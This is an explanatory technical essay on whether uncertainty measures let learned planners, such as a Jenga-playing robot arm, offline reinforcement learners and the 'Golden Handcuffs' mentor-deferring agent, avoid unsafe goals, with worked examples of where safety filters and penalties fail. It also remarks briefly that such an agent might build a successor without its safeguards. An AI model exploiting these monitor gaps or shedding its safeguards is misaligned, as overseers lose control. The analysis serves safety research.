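# Whether learned planners become uncertain enough about unsafe and unfamiliar goals for safety guarantees to hold

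## How a learned planner uses uncertainty to avoid danger

A learned planner chooses goals or action sequences using a model learned from data. Examples include some robots that plan from camera images and agents that use a language model to decide what to do next. Because no such model is always right, many planners also compute an uncertainty measure, a number that should be high where the model's predictions are unreliable, and avoid options where it is high. Some arguments that a planner will never choose an unsafe goal depend heavily on this avoidance, and on the assumption that the uncertainty grows without limit on unsafe goals.

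A goal g is a target state, instruction or subgoal that the planner may adopt. It is unsafe if pursuing it would break a stated safety constraint in the real environment, whatever the model predicts.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a robot arm to play Jenga. The arm has to pull a block out of a wooden tower and lay it on top, and the safety constraint is that the tower stays up. The training data came from 720 recorded attempts. The arm succeeded in 480, failed in 90, and moved at random without touching the tower in the other 150. The tower can collapse in so many ways that most of them don't appear among the 90 failures.

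### Planning by imagined outcomes

The robot learns from recordings like these to build a world model, which predicts the results of actions. The model compresses camera images into a latent state, a short list of numbers that describes the situation. It then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Feeding each prediction back into the model with another action produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states.

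Planning is then a search over rollouts. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The planner receives an image of the goal, such as a tower with the block on top, and encodes it as a latent state. It draws a batch of random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the world model on each one, and scores each by the squared distance between the last imagined state and the goal state. It keeps the few best, refits the distribution to them and draws again. After several rounds, the mean of the distribution is the plan. The robot carries out the start of the plan, then replans from its new state; in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), it replans after each action. A planner with several goals can compare them in the same way, by how well the best rollout for each turns out. This score is the value of the goal, V(g).

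The weakness of V(g) is that it depends entirely on predicted outcomes. The planner's random candidates often look nothing like the purposeful movements in the training data. Couso Coddou and colleagues describe a random candidate for a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints as "a twitch, not a gait", and the model's predictions for it are unreliable. In their experiments, ordinary planning reached 87% of goals 20 steps away but only 42% of goals 80 steps away. Distant goals are harder anyway, but the mismatch explains part of the drop, since success at 80 steps rose to 62% when the researchers changed the action space so that the planner's candidates resembled the training data.

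Prediction errors don't cancel out, because the planner picks the candidate with the best predicted outcome and is therefore more likely to choose a bad plan that an error makes look good. Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of two forbidden regions. In the world model's rollout of a drive into that region, the car jumped out again and reappeared somewhere safe. The Jenga equivalent would be a rollout in which the arm yanks a bottom block out sideways and the tower stands undisturbed, because the data never showed such a pull toppling it.

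### Lack of knowledge and plain randomness

To protect against this kind of error, a planner needs to identify where its model lacks data, which is only one of the reasons an outcome can be uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data is collected. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat. The classifier fails on many cats, and more cat pictures would help. The example of aleatoric uncertainty is measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings vary slightly however often the measurement is repeated.

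Some blocks in the tower stick slightly more on one pull than on the next, and this variation, called aleatoric uncertainty, would remain even after ten thousand recorded pulls. If no recording contains a tower twisted by a few degrees, uncertainty about how one behaves is epistemic, because it comes from missing data. A planner that treated both kinds alike would avoid well-practised pulls merely because they are a bit random, so Seo and colleagues isolate the epistemic part. However, a familiar pull that topples the tower one time in three is still a bad idea despite having little epistemic uncertainty, and they acknowledge that their method does not account for aleatoric uncertainty.

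### How the common measures are computed

*Ensemble disagreement* is the spread among the predictions of several separately trained models. The engineer typically trains five copies of a model on the same data from different random starting points. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain that the copies will probably agree on inputs similar to the training data and may disagree on inputs that differ from it. Suppose five copies predict how many degrees the tower will lean after a pull. For an ordinary pull they give 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1, a variance of 0.5. For a strange one they give 1, 4, 15, 2 and 8, a variance of 32.5. If each copy also predicts how noisy the outcome will be, the variance of the copies' mean predictions estimates the epistemic uncertainty, and the average of their noise variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty.

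*Bayesian posterior variance* starts from the observation that many settings of a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would fit the data about equally well. Instead of settling on one, the Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over all of them. It begins with a prior distribution P(w) over weights w and updates it on the data D by Bayes' rule:

P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D)

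The prediction is an average over weights under this posterior distribution, and the variance of the predictions across weights measures epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute these exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate them. Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that takes little compute, repeats the prediction with a different random subset of the network's units switched off each time and measures how much the predictions vary.

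*Density of the training data* measures uncertainty without using disagreement. The engineer fits a probability density p(x) to the training inputs, or to the network's internal features of them, and takes U = −log p(x), which is higher where training examples are sparser. The choice of x matters a good deal. Seo and colleagues got much worse results from the density of imagined latent states alone than from the density of states together with actions, because a world model given a strange action tends to predict an ordinary state.

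*Predictive entropy*, H = −Σ p log p, applies when the model assigns a probability p to each outcome in a list. If the model gives the tower even odds of standing or falling, the entropy is 1 bit; at 90% to 10% it is about 0.47 bits, and at certainty it is zero. Classifiers and language models already produce such probabilities, so the measure takes almost no extra computation. But it mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, since a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit even when the model has learned the odds exactly. With an ensemble, subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives an estimate of the epistemic part, a correction Valdenegro-Toro also describes.

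Most of these measures apply to a single prediction, but a planner needs one number for a whole goal. It can add up the uncertainty along the rollout or take the highest uncertainty at any step. The result is U(g), which the safety argument depends on.

### Calibration, shift and the two ways to be wrong

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives the tower an 80% chance of surviving each of a hundred pulls, the tower should survive about eighty of them. If the tower survives only sixty, the model is overconfident.

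Rudner and Toner think good calibration is achievable in the laboratory but difficult under distribution shift, a change between the data a model was trained on and the data it encounters in use. Their example is a self-driving car that learned on the roads of San Francisco and then encounters snow in Boston. For the Jenga robot, the shift might be a heavier set of blocks or a different table. Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution, or OOD, and a calibrated model is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on them, even though the planner needs an uncertainty measure mainly for these inputs.

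Any threshold on U(g) can miss an unsafe or unfamiliar case whose uncertainty stays below it, or raise a false alarm on a safe or familiar case whose uncertainty exceeds it. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the increase can be much larger than the reduction. Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated car, with training data that contained a thousand safe drives and no visits to the forbidden area. With the threshold calibrated on held-out drives, their safety monitor recognised 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of safe states recognised to 98% but reduced the share of unsafe ones to 43%, so the monitor missed more than half of the unsafe states. Lowering it by 0.3 gave 85% and 96%, an increase of eight percentage points in false alarms.

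### Penalty and threshold

Planners put U(g) to work in two ways. The first is to subtract it from the value, so that the planner maximises

V(g) − λU(g)

where λ is a positive weight that sets how cautious the planner is. The formula comes from *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning behaviour from a fixed dataset without further trial and error, which applies it to the reward at every imagined step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the purpose: the model should not "hallucinate profitable transitions in unknown regions". How much protection this buys depends on λ. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a four-legged robot's control policy earned more imagined reward without the penalty but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty reduced the uncertainty and lowered the imagined reward. It also narrowed the gap between the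 reward in imagination and the reward in the simulator, which suggests that some of the lost reward had never been real.

The other way is for the planner to refuse the goal or ask for help when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that estimates how far the robot's proposed action is from what an expert would do. If the estimate is at or below the threshold, the robot acts. Otherwise, an expert supplies the action.

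KnowNo, a robot planner that uses a language model, follows a related rule. It keeps every candidate action that remains plausible, proceeds if there is only one, and asks for help if there are several (summarised in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds the option "none of the above", so that a robot that cannot do the task at all asks a person to intervene instead of choosing the least bad action that would fail.

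The Jenga robot has a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces any it predicts to be unsafe, without asking a person. The filter counts an imagined state as a failure if a classifier labels it a collapse or if its uncertainty exceeds the threshold. It also checks for future failures, so that it replaces an action while a safe alternative still exists. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) uses the same kind of filter for a robot arm that pulls the middle block from a stack of three.

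An uncertainty penalty and an uncertainty threshold can lead a planner to different choices. Suppose an ordinary pull has value 10 and uncertainty 1, while a spectacular one has value 25 and uncertainty 8. If the penalty is λ times the uncertainty, then with λ = 1 the scores are 9 and 17, and the planner chooses the spectacular pull. With λ = 3 the scores are 7 and 1, and it chooses the ordinary one. A threshold of 5 would rule out the spectacular pull whatever its value. Under a penalty, a large enough predicted value can outweigh the uncertainty, and this is a real risk because the predicted value comes from the same model whose reliability is in doubt.

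### The divergence assumption

The divergence assumption removes this problem by supposing that U(g) goes to infinity for unsafe goals. If this holds, no finite value can outweigh the penalty for any positive λ, and any finite threshold will catch unsafe goals, so the engineer no longer has to get λ or the threshold exactly right. *MOPO* relies on a milder, related assumption that u is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action. This is enough to show that the penalised score never overstates the true one.

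An uncertainty measure is appealing because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. The ordinary way to keep a robot from knocking over a tower is to train a classifier on examples of towers falling over, which protects against the collapses in the collection and perhaps against similar ones. Any list of forbidden outcomes has the same limit, because someone has to think of an outcome before listing it. An uncertainty measure requires only data on what the model already predicts well. Everything else counts as suspect by default, including the dangers that Rudner and Toner call "unknown unknowns". Seo and colleagues hope to catch such dangers by using epistemic uncertainty as a proxy for hazards missing from the training data, although they say their filter does not guarantee zero failures.

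This approach relies on two assumptions that need separate evidence. The first is that U(g) rises when a goal is unfamiliar, so that the model gives the twisted tower and the heavier blocks high uncertainty instead of making a confident mistake. Experiments on uncertainty measures can test this without considering safety. The second is that unsafe goals are unfamiliar. The Jenga robot gives some reason to doubt this, because its training data include 90 failures. A model that had learned those failures well would predict a similar collapse accurately and with low uncertainty, leaving the separate classifier as the only safeguard.

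## What a safety proof requires of the uncertainty measure

The divergence assumption is that U(g) = ∞ for every unsafe goal g. No working planner meets it, because the program that computes U(g) returns a finite number. Under a looser reading, where U(g) grows past any given bound as g gets further from the training data, each actual goal still has finite uncertainty because it lies at a finite distance from the data. The planner's choice then depends on how large that uncertainty is. It makes sense to treat the assumption as an idealisation and work out what a planner needs in its place.

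### How large a gap is enough

Suppose the planner picks the goal with the highest V(g) − λU(g), no predicted value exceeds Vmax, and at least one safe goal is available, with value V0 and uncertainty U0. The safe goal scores V0 − λU0. An unsafe goal scores at most Vmax − λU(g), so the planner never picks it if

Vmax − λU(g) < V0 − λU0,

which rearranges to

U(g) > U0 + (Vmax − V0)/λ.

With Vmax = 10, V0 = 6, U0 = 0.5 and λ = 2, every unsafe goal must have an uncertainty above 2.5. Raising λ to 20 lowers this threshold to 0.7.

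So a finite gap is enough whenever predicted values have a ceiling, and they usually do. If the reward at each step is at most r, and the planner discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the total can't exceed r/(1 − γ). That is 10r for γ = 0.9 and 100r for γ = 0.99, so a planner that looks further ahead needs either a wider gap or a larger λ. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly concludes that a penalty of the same order as the maximum value is large enough for a proof about *MOPO*, if it applies everywhere the data don't cover. *ROSARL* (2023) proves a similar result for agents whose designer already knows which end states are unsafe. Any penalty beyond a finite threshold makes the best policy avoid those states as reliably as any policy can, whatever the other rewards are.

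The gap is difficult to guarantee because it must hold for every unsafe goal, and a planner that maximises will find any exception. Suppose an unsafe goal has value 9 and uncertainty 0.4. Its value is higher than the safe goal's and its uncertainty is lower, so it wins at every positive λ, for example by 8.2 to 5 at λ = 2 and by 1 to −4 at λ = 20. Tuning λ changes how much the difference in uncertainty counts, but not which goal is more uncertain.

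Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, reports a case where penalising uncertainty seems to have made a robot less safe. The simulated robot had to cross a ten-metre arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. At each step it chose among 50 imagined action sequences, with a penalty of λ times the disagreement among an ensemble of models. It collided in 26% of episodes without the penalty, 30% at λ = 1 and 34% at λ = 5. With 200 episodes per setting, some of that rise may be chance, but the penalty was meant to reduce collisions. Wang attributes the result to the models disagreeing where the robot's distance sensor gave an ambiguous view or data were sparse, while collisions happen next to obstacles. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to a collision was only about 0.11. Avoiding unpredictable places therefore pushed the robot into predictable ones, some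 of them narrow corridors. A penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut collisions to 1% at the same λ. Wang limits the finding to robots with a partial view and abrupt costs, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better where the robot sees everything and the physics is smooth.

Even when the ordering is right, a large λ can also make the planner reject a more valuable safe goal. A second safe goal with value 9 and uncertainty 0.7 scores 7.6 at λ = 2, above the familiar goal's 5. At λ = 20 it scores −5, and the planner chooses the familiar goal, which scores −4. As λ grows further, the planner in effect minimises uncertainty and ignores value, and the Jenga robot makes only the pull it has practised most.

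Testing is unlikely to establish anything about every goal once a planner can combine goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a result about the performance of any non-optimal agent that follows a fixed rule based on its current state and goal. For any failure rate below 100%, measured relative to the best possible agent, some long enough compound goal makes this agent exceed it. Shortfalls compound, so an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes ten steps only 35% of the time.

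Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time. Suppose a transition has a probability of 50%. If the agent fails at most 5% more often than the best agent on a family of test goals up to 49 subgoals long, the estimate of that probability implied by its behaviour is off by at most 0.025. This bound helps an engineer decide where a plan can rely on the model. But the safety argument also needs a claim about goals that nobody has certified.

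### When the planner picks at random

The calculation so far covers a planner that always picks the highest-scoring goal. Some planners sample instead, giving each goal a probability proportional to exp(score/T), where the temperature T sets how random the choice is. With λ = 2, the safe goal above has a score of 5. An unsafe goal with value 10 and uncertainty 5, twice the threshold of 2.5, has a score of 0. At T = 1, the planner still picks it about 0.67% of the time. If there are a thousand such goals, their combined weight is nearly seven times that of the safe goal, and the planner picks an unsafe goal 87% of the time.

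To keep the odds of an unsafe choice below ε when there are N unsafe goals, each of them needs

U(g) > U0 + (Vmax − V0 + T ln(N/ε))/λ.

For N = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and T = 1, the requirement rises from 2.5 to about 9.4. Even then, a planner that makes a thousand independent choices can have a 63% chance of picking at least one unsafe goal. No finite gap brings this probability to zero, but the infinite uncertainty in the divergence assumption does. A hard threshold also gives zero probability to the goals it catches, because it removes them before the draw. Conformal prediction is one way to set such a threshold.

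A planner that draws candidate goals at random and then takes the best can also fail because it may not draw a safe one. If one goal in ten is safe and the planner draws twenty, all twenty are unsafe about 12% of the time. Unless the planner can reject them all, it then picks an unsafe goal, however well U(g) distinguishes safe goals from unsafe ones.

### Bounding the model's error

The published proofs assume that uncertainty is at least as large as the model's error. They don't assume that it diverges, or even that it is high on unsafe goals. The clearest examples come from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns behaviour from a fixed dataset.

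*MOPO* measures this error as the distance between the model's predicted distribution of next states and the true one. It calls an uncertainty measure u(s, a) an admissible error estimator if u is at least as large as the error for every state s and action a. The proof starts from the difference between a policy's imagined return and its real return, which equals γ times the sum, over the imagined steps, of how much more the predicted next state is worth than the real one. True values can't exceed r/(1 − γ), so the overestimate at each step is at most r/(1 − γ) times the error, and therefore at most r/(1 − γ) times u. Subtracting λu from the reward at every imagined step, with λ = γr/(1 − γ), makes the imagined return a lower bound on the real one.

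The theorem then compares the learned policy π̂ with any other policy π:

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π),

where η is the real return and ε(π) is the discounted uncertainty that π accumulates in the model. The factor of 2 is there because the model may undervalue π by as much as λε(π), and the penalty takes off the same amount again. The policy that produced the data should have a small ε, so the learned policy should do about as well as that policy or better.

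Admissibility alone is easy to achieve. Under *MOPO*'s preferred distance, no error can exceed 2, so setting u = 2 everywhere satisfies the assumption. But this subtracts the same amount from every option at every step, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change. It is harder to keep u above the error where the model is wrong and small where it is right.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the return, so a high return implies safe behavior only if the reward function penalizes unsafe behavior. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that planning can fail even when a model predicts physical consequences accurately, because the objective may leave out something that matters. A Jenga robot with a perfect model has u = 0 everywhere and satisfies the assumption, but if its reward function has no penalty for collapse, it can still knock the tower over.

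Data can refute admissibility by showing an error larger than u on a recorded action, but they can't confirm it, because the condition also covers actions missing from the dataset, which are the reason for the penalty. In its experiments, *MOPO* uses the largest noise level that any model in an ensemble predicts, an estimator it acknowledges "lacks theoretical guarantees", and sets λ by hand. The method scored higher than MBPO, the unpenalised method it builds on, on 11 of 12 benchmark datasets. On a task where a simulated four-legged robot had to run at an angle after learning only from data of running straight ahead, MOPO scored 2,531 and MBPO scored 14. These results are good evidence that the penalty improves returns. They provide little evidence about whether u bounds the error, since an estimate that is too low in places could produce the same scores.

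*MOReL* (2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a hard cutoff. A detector labels a state-action pair as known only if the model's accuracy there can be guaranteed to within a chosen tolerance. Any rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to a HALT state, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ. Returns in this pessimistic model are approximate lower bounds on returns in the real environment. The proof takes the detector as given, and the paper notes that the detector depends on "the ability to guarantee the accuracy" and is not a property of the model. In practice, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the detector marks a pair as unknown when the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, and models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer.

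Jin, Yang and Wang's 2021 paper on pessimism in offline reinforcement learning relaxes the requirement slightly. Their "uncertainty quantifier" must bound the error in the agent's one-step-ahead value estimate at every state and action, but only with probability 1 − ξ over the possible datasets. The learned policy then falls short of the best one by at most twice the uncertainty that the best policy accumulates. They construct such a quantifier for environments whose rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. Without some structure of this kind, data on the recorded actions doesn't limit the error for actions missing from the dataset.

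### Error bars on the constraint itself

In research on safe exploration, where an agent must stay safe while it is still learning, uncertainty is instead an error bar on the agent's prediction of how unsafe an action is.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the simplest version of this requirement. It assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true cost c lies within an error bar Γ of the prediction μ for every state and action. The agent takes only actions with μ + Γ < b, where b is the cost limit, so c < b with the same probability. If no action meets this condition, the agent makes an emergency stop.

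Suppose the Jenga tower may lean by at most 10 degrees. A pull with a predicted lean of 6 degrees and an error bar of 3 passes the test, but the same pull with an error bar of 5 fails. A well-recorded bad pull, with a predicted lean of 14 degrees and an error bar of 0.5, also fails, although a planner that checked only uncertainty would have allowed it. The proof therefore holds even when unsafe actions are familiar, but it requires someone to have stated the constraint and measured the quantity it limits, so it doesn't cover dangers that nobody listed. No theorem of this kind covers the Jenga filter that Seo and colleagues built.

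The same paper shows that the error bar must also not be too wide. Suppose some policy always stays below the limit by a margin ζ. If Γ is never more than ζ/2, that policy's actions always remain available. For example, a pull that really leans 7 degrees is 3 degrees below the limit. With Γ at 1.5, the prediction is at most 8.5 and the upper end of the bar is at most 10. An infinite error bar would block every action and leave only the emergency stop. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call that stop a restrictive requirement, because it amounts to being able to stop time in any state. A robot arm can't do that halfway through a bad pull.

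The usual source for the error bar is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at a new point from observations at similar points. A function called the kernel defines similarity. The model returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and larger further away. For a multiplier β, the claim that the proofs need is

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z) for every input z,

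with probability at least 1 − δ, where f is the true function. These papers call such a model "well-calibrated". That is much stronger than calibration in the ordinary sense, which concerns only averages. Here the error bar has to contain the truth at every input at once. If it does, the planner can treat every outcome inside the bar as possible. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) gives the reasoning: if all the next states that the model allows are safe, the real one is too.

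The claim can be proved if f belongs to the class of functions that the kernel defines and has a norm of at most B. The norm measures roughly how sharply f varies relative to the variation typical under the kernel. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) sets β from B, the accepted probability of visiting an unsafe state, and how much the observations could reveal about f. It then proves that the agent explores everything it can reach safely without entering an unsafe state. The proof does not require σ to grow without limit. The variance of the usual Gaussian process levels off far from the data, and the later proofs explicitly assume that the kernel is bounded.

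*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to agents with continuous states and actions. The proof assumes a norm bound B, limits on how fast the dynamics and the cost can change, Gaussian noise, and a starting set of policies already known to be safe. The agent retains every model that is consistent with its error bars and estimates each policy's cost under the worst of these models. It adds a policy to the safe set only if that worst-case cost, plus an allowance for how far the new policy differs from one already in the set, stays within the budget. Under these assumptions, the agent stays safe throughout learning and finds a near-optimal policy after finitely many episodes.

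Wendl and colleagues start from a single cautious policy instead, which has to be safe under every model consistent with the agent's initial knowledge. At each step the agent adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of what will follow if it takes its proposed action and then hands over to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts. Finding the worst model exactly is intractable, so they add λσ to the cost at every step and prove that this is pessimistic enough when

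λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d)β/σ₀,

where C is the larger of the maximum cost and the kernel's ceiling, d is the number of state dimensions and σ₀ is the noise level. The formula gives large penalties. For C = 1, γ = 0.99, four dimensions, β = 2 and a noise level of 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.01 at one step then adds about 59 to the predicted cost, although the actual cost of a step can't exceed 1. An agent with this λ would hand over to the cautious policy almost everywhere until its model was extremely precise.

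In both papers, "safe" means that the expected total cost stays within a budget, with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy that occasionally topples the tower can satisfy this if the budget is large enough.

The weak point is B. As and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues say that safety is unattainable without some prior knowledge, and B is part of that knowledge. Observations can show that B is too small, if f varies more sharply than the bound permits, but not that it is large enough, because f might be smooth at every sampled point and spike between two of them. Fiedler and colleagues examined this problem in a 2024 paper on safe Bayesian optimisation, which uses Gaussian processes to tune a machine's settings by trial without breaking a constraint. They found that implementations typically replace the β from the theory with a rule of thumb, which invalidates the safety guarantee. They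 also identified the need to know B as a central obstacle to real-world use and proposed an algorithm that needs only a limit on how steeply the function can change. An engineer may be able to derive such a limit from the physics, though it is still an assumption.

Neural networks depart further from the theory. Both safe-exploration papers suggest recalibrating a network's error bars after training. This can correct how often the bars contain the true value on data like the held-out sample, but the theorem requires them to contain it everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited.

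### The Golden Handcuffs agent

One recent proof derives safety from unfamiliarity alone, without a list of hazards or a norm bound. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another policy, when its uncertainty makes it expect a bad enough future.

The agent holds a Bayesian prior over every environment a computer program could simulate, and weights each one by 2^(−n), where n is the length in bits of its shortest description. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects more of them and has little left to gain.

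Now consider an event E that has never happened, such as the tower being set on fire. One of the environments in the prior behaves exactly like the real one until E first occurs and then pays −L forever. No past observation counts against it, because E has not occurred. Its weight depends only on how many extra bits it takes to describe E. Once E does occur, this environment and others like it hold some probability p, and the agent's expected value is at most

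1 − (L + 1)p.

The agent hands over whenever its expected value is −1 or less, which happens if p is at least 2/(L + 1). For L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough. The agent can also foresee the drop, so it doesn't choose an action that would complete E. This argument again relies on a finite gap rather than a divergence, with L in the role of λ. Although p is small, multiplying it by L makes the expected loss large enough to outweigh the best reward the agent could hope for.

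Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E in the record of actions and observations. The safety theorem states that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for a fixed constant C, the agent never triggers E until a mentor has done so. This protection wears off as E recurs, and if L is a thousand times larger than the minimum, the protection covers roughly the first 36 occurrences.

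Under the capability theorem, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but a vanishing share of steps. To learn from the mentors, it also hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for stretches that slowly lengthen. The share of excepted steps shrinks slowly. With γ = 0.99, the theorem's schedule implies that the agent still spends about 70% of its time under a mentor after a million steps, and about 4% after a trillion.

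The L that the guarantee requires doubles with every bit of K(E). An event that takes 20 bits to describe needs an L of about a million even if C is ignored, and one that takes 100 bits needs about 10^30. A program that recognises a toppled tower in camera images would surely be much longer than 100 bits. A larger L also makes the agent more cautious, and Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on the expected number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L. The agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it won't be the first to do something that is simple to describe but that its mentors can't do, however beneficial. It is only as safe as its mentors, and it might build a successor that lacks its safeguards.

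The assumption about the world is weak, since it requires only that the true environment be computable. But nobody can compute the prior, as Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge. They mention a variant that guards only against events a program can recognise quickly, but it would still be very slow. They hope that large neural networks approximate the ideal predictor well enough to be used in its place.

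Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, calculates how accurate the approximation must be for an agent with a fixed time horizon. Let b bound how far the learned predictor's probabilities can differ from the ideal ones under any policy the agent considers. The learned and ideal agents are guaranteed to make the same decision about handing over to the mentor only if the ideal value is more than (L + 1)b from the threshold. The highest possible value is 1 and the threshold is −1, so the distance is at most 2 when the agent keeps control. The guarantee can therefore cover those cases only if b < 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% for L = 999 and about two in a million for L = 1,000,000. Suwandi also gives a cautious rule that raises the threshold by (L + 1)b, so that the learned agent hands over whenever the ideal agent would. If b is above the same limit, the raised threshold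 is higher than any value the agent could expect, and the mentor is always in charge.

Ordinary training gives little assurance of such accuracy. To certify b = 0.002, the predictor's excess loss over a whole episode could be no more than about a hundred-thousandth of a bit, even if the agent behaved in use exactly as it did in training. In a situation that arises in one training episode in a thousand, the error can be a thousand times larger than the average. Training gives no guarantee for novel situations, which are the ones the handover is meant to deal with.

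Matching all of the ideal agent's handover decisions wouldn't be enough for a safety proof either. Suwandi gives an example with two equally likely worlds and two actions, where the first action succeeds only in the first world and the second only in the second. The ideal agent is indifferent and takes the first action. An agent whose learned predictor rates the second action even slightly higher takes the second. Neither agent hands over. In the first world the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned agent always fails, although the predictor's average error can be arbitrarily small.

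### Planners that seek uncertainty

In all these arguments, uncertainty is a penalty. An agent that explores in order to learn often treats it as a bonus, because it can learn the most from the goals it knows least about. AdaGoal, a method discussed in *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026), picks the goal on which an ensemble disagrees most. Another method, DISCOVER, picks the goal that maximises the ensemble's average estimate of reachability plus β times the ensemble's disagreement.

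SUN measures novelty by counting visits. It scores a goal g as V(s, g)/n, where V(s, g) is between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly the agent can expect to reach g from its current state s, and n is the number of visits to g or nearby states. A goal with V = 0.9 and 100 visits scores 0.009, while one with V = 0.3 and a single visit scores 0.3. An unreachable goal scores zero, however novel it is. The score includes no penalty for harmful goals. The agent draws its candidate goals only from states it has already visited, but the route to a rarely visited state may still be dangerous.

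If a planner adds uncertainty to a goal's value instead of subtracting it, a good uncertainty measure makes the planner less safe. In the earlier example, an unsafe goal with value 10 and uncertainty 2.5 only ties with the safe goal when the planner subtracts 2U(g). When the planner adds 2U(g), the unsafe goal scores 15 and the safe goal scores 7. If the divergence assumption held, a planner that explores this way would choose an unsafe goal whenever one was available.

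As and colleagues count uncertainty against a policy in the first stage and in its favour in the second. Their agent first excludes any policy whose worst-case cost exceeds the budget, then picks the remaining policy that leads to the most uncertain states. Each visit narrows the error bars there, which lets the agent prove that more policies are safe. This works as long as the error bars are wide enough in the first stage. If they are too narrow somewhere, the agent may accept an unsafe policy as safe, and the second stage favours that policy if the model is still relatively uncertain about where it leads.

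## Which uncertainty measures can grow without bound

A planner whose predicted values have a ceiling needs only a finite gap in uncertainty between safe and unsafe goals, so an uncertainty measure with a ceiling of its own can still work. The ceiling does restrict λ. If U(g) never exceeds Umax, no unsafe goal can clear the gap unless

λ > (Vmax − V0)/(Umax − U0).

With Vmax = 10, V0 = 6 and U0 = 0.5, as before, λ must exceed 8 if U(g) cannot exceed 1. If U(g) can grow without bound, any positive λ is enough for goals far enough from the training data. Which case applies depends on the limit each measure approaches as an input moves away from the data.

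*Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) calls a measure distance-aware if it rises steadily with the distance to the nearest training point. Such a measure can still have a ceiling. For example, 1 − e^(−d) rises at every distance d but never reaches 1. A measure that eventually goes to infinity can also dip along the way, and a planner that penalises uncertainty would favour the points where it dips. Because it is impossible to check every point for dips, *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) samples test points and reports the fraction of directions in which uncertainty rises away from the nearest training point. Even with a score of 95%, a planner's search could still find the one direction in twenty where uncertainty does not rise.

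### Gaussian processes, distances and densities

The variance of a Gaussian process at a new point x is the prior variance minus whatever the observations explain:

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(G + s²I)⁻¹kₓ

Here k is the kernel, kₓ lists its values between x and the training inputs, G holds its values between each pair of training inputs, and s² is the noise variance. A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, so k(x, x) is the same everywhere. With the usual bell-shaped kernel, the second term approaches zero far from the data, so the variance levels off at the prior variance, k(x, x).

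With one observation at 0, a prior variance of 1, a length scale of 1 (the distance over which the function typically changes) and a noise variance of 0.01, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−x²)/1.01. The variance is 0.01 at the observation, 0.64 at distance 1, 0.98 at distance 2 and 0.9999 at distance 3, and it never exceeds 1. More observations can only lower the variance. The engineer sets the upper limit by choosing the prior variance, and raising that limit has much the same effect as increasing λ.

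*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) uses this kernel as an example of well-behaved uncertainty, which is low near the data and high everywhere else. D'Angelo and Henning attribute this behavior to the kernel, not to Bayes' rule. If a model allows only two hypotheses, which disagree at every input, then once the data rule one out, no epistemic uncertainty remains at any input, however far from the data. A very wide neural network with random weights also behaves like a Gaussian process, with a kernel that depends on the network's architecture. For common architectures, D'Angelo and Henning found that the exact Bayesian uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training inputs, and results for networks of ordinary width were consistent with this.

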